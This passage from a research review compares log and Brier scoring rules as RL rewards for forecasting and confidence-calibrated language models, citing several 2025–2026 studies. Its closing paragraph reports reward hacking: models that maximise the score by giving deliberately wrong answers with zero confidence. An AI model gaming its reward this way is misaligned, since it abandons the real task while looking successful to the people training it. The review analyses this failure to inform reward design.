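Turtel and colleagues suggest that a low-bias, noisy forecaster suits users who can average many forecasts, while a less noisy one suits users who act on a single forecast. But averaging may not remove all of the Brier-trained models' extra noise, which was still present after this analysis averaged each run's five forecasts.

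The statistical model gives each of the three differences a probability above 99.9%. These probabilities assume normally distributed signals, and only three training runs used each reward. The contrast in information and noise is the study's most interesting finding, but it needs to be replicated with another model and another set of questions.

### How far the comparison reaches

The study didn't test an unbounded reward, because forecasts were clipped at 0.001 and 0.999, which limited the worst log reward to about −6.9. The runs do test the log score's extra weight at probabilities such as 1% and 99%, but not an infinite or very large penalty. The prompt specified a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and gave 0.75 as an example. If the models usually wrote two decimals, clipping changed the reward only when they wrote exactly 0 or 1.

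All five rewards also shared one learning rate, and all five models stopped at step 200. The stopping point alone could change the rewards' ranking. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service Turtel and colleagues used, includes test results at regular intervals for GLM-5.3 trained on one minus the squared error. The model scored 0.822 at step 32, 0.806 at step 48 and 0.841 at step 64. These swings are many times larger than the gap between the log and Brier rewards. The recipe used a learning rate five times as high and only 256 test questions, so Turtel and colleagues probably had steadier runs, but they report only the final results.

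Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which makes tools for building forecasting data sets and used them to build this one. The company has an interest in showing that training on real outcomes works, but no obvious interest in which score performs best.

### What other forecasting systems train on

Most forecasting systems of 2025 and 2026 use the Brier score. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with minus the squared error as the reward. They justify this choice by arguing that the Brier score's bounded range limits the variance, so dropping the division by the standard deviation, which leaves training more exposed to extreme rewards, does less harm.

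Their runs also show that a bounded reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case the model called an outcome "almost zero" in its reasoning and then answered 0.000. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some outputs mixed Chinese and English or turned into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text before training on about 100,000 more questions. The resulting model had a Brier score of −0.192, compared with −0.215 before training and −0.151 for the market's prices.

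Later systems, including *AlphaBet*, made the same choice. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents on questions about events that have not happened yet, uses minus the squared error. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains an agent to search for evidence before it forecasts, uses one minus the squared error, and the added constant is harmless. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) add a reward for correct answers because they found that the Brier score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions.

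*FutureWorld* and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* give unreadable outputs a reward of −1, and the Thinking Machines recipe, which uses a shifted scale, gives them 0. In each case, an unreadable output gets the same reward as an answer that is certain and wrong.

The main exception to using the Brier score as the reward comes from Lightning Rod Labs itself. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (January 2026) used the log score to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. They clipped forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 "for numerical stability", took four samples per question and again left out the division. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved from −0.247 to −0.179 and the ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104. They chose the log score because it is strictly proper and penalises overconfident errors heavily,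 but they did not train a model with the Brier score for comparison.

Only one of these teams, the forecasting company Mantic, reports a problem with the log score. It trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions and described the work in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026). Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggests that the Brier score's bounded range may reduce gradient variance. It gives no figures for this comparison.

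Mantic's experience seems to conflict with that of Turtel and colleagues, whose models trained with the log score ended up at least as good as those trained with the Brier score. Both groups used the same model, number of samples per question and training service, and both left out the division. A difference in how the models express their forecasts may explain the conflict.

Mantic's model describes a distribution over when the event will next happen, and the program uses it to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. This probability can be extreme by accident. Suppose the distribution is normal, with a mean of 60 days from now and a standard deviation of 10 days, and the deadline is 10 days away. The implied probability is about 0.00003%, and if the event happens in time, the log score is −15. Mantic doesn't mention clipping. If it used none, its comparison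 is closer to a test of an unbounded reward than anything in the August study, and there would be reason to try clipping the reported probabilities before concluding that the log score is unsuitable.

The model improved on the log score even though it was trained with the Brier reward. Mantic tests its models with a rescaled log score on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's result from 38.6 to 45.8, which corresponds to the average log score rising from −0.426 to −0.376.

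Results from different systems can't show which score is better, because the systems also differ in their models, questions and access to news. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, declines to rank systems across papers, citing an audit that found substantial gaps in what benchmark papers disclose. The Brier score's popularity is therefore weak evidence for it. Apart from Mantic's remark, the choice of score seems to be based more on convention and convenience than on experiment.

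### Confidence in long answers

One comparison outside forecasting favours the log score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each sentence of a long factual answer. A second model checks each sentence against evidence and grades its accuracy on the same scale. With both numbers divided by 10, the reward for a confidence c and a grade f is based on

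f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

averaged over the sentences. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the absolute and the squared difference between c and f. They report that all three brought confidence and accuracy closer together and that the log version worked best, which they attribute to its being a proper scoring rule that punishes overconfident errors sharply.

When a sentence is simply right or wrong, the absolute difference amounts to the linear reward from the rain example, and the squared difference is the Brier score. Of the two, only the Brier score is proper, so properness can explain an advantage of the log reward over the absolute difference but not over the squared difference. An advantage over the squared difference has to come from the size of the penalties or from the way the model learns. The log formula also gives minus infinity when the model rates a partly true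 sentence 0, so the program must have limited the reward in some way, which makes this another comparison between bounded rewards.

Another result in the paper suggests that the choice of score isn't decisive. Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs and uses no scoring rule. Each sentence's confidence equals its grade in the better output and is a random different number in the worse one. The next table gives the mean squared difference between confidence and grade (lower is better) for Llama on fixed answers from three sets of questions.

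| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.108 | 0.209 | 0.217 |
| Supervised training on the grades | 0.091 | 0.166 | 0.180 |
| Log reward | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.113 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

DPO did about as well as the log reward, and both did much better than supervised training. However, a copy of the model graded the outputs in the log-reward runs, while the stronger GPT-4o graded them in the standard DPO runs. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO did slightly worse when a model graded its own outputs.

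*REHEARSE* (2025) compares the log and Brier scores without changing the model's parameters. The model plays 50 rounds of a game in which it states its confidence and then receives its score, and the record of the game goes into the prompt for later questions. Across two models, two data sets and five repetitions, log feedback did better on 11 of 16 measurements. Its average advantage was 0.011 in ECE and 0.007 in Brier score, within one standard deviation of the repetitions. The result points in the same direction as the seed runs of Turtel and colleagues, but putting scores in a model's prompt is very different from using them to update its parameters.

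All of these comparisons keep the event largely outside the model's control, or add some other incentive to answer well. In long answers, a model could earn a high confidence reward by writing false sentences and rating them 0. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for informativeness, and report that the answers stayed about as accurate. Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to answer questions and state its confidence, using either the log score or the Brier score as the whole reward, with no added incentive. On easy problems from the BigMath set, the model got 0.01% right under the log score and 0.03% under the Brier score, compared with 95.4% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. A model can always give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns a score of 0, the highest possible under either rule.
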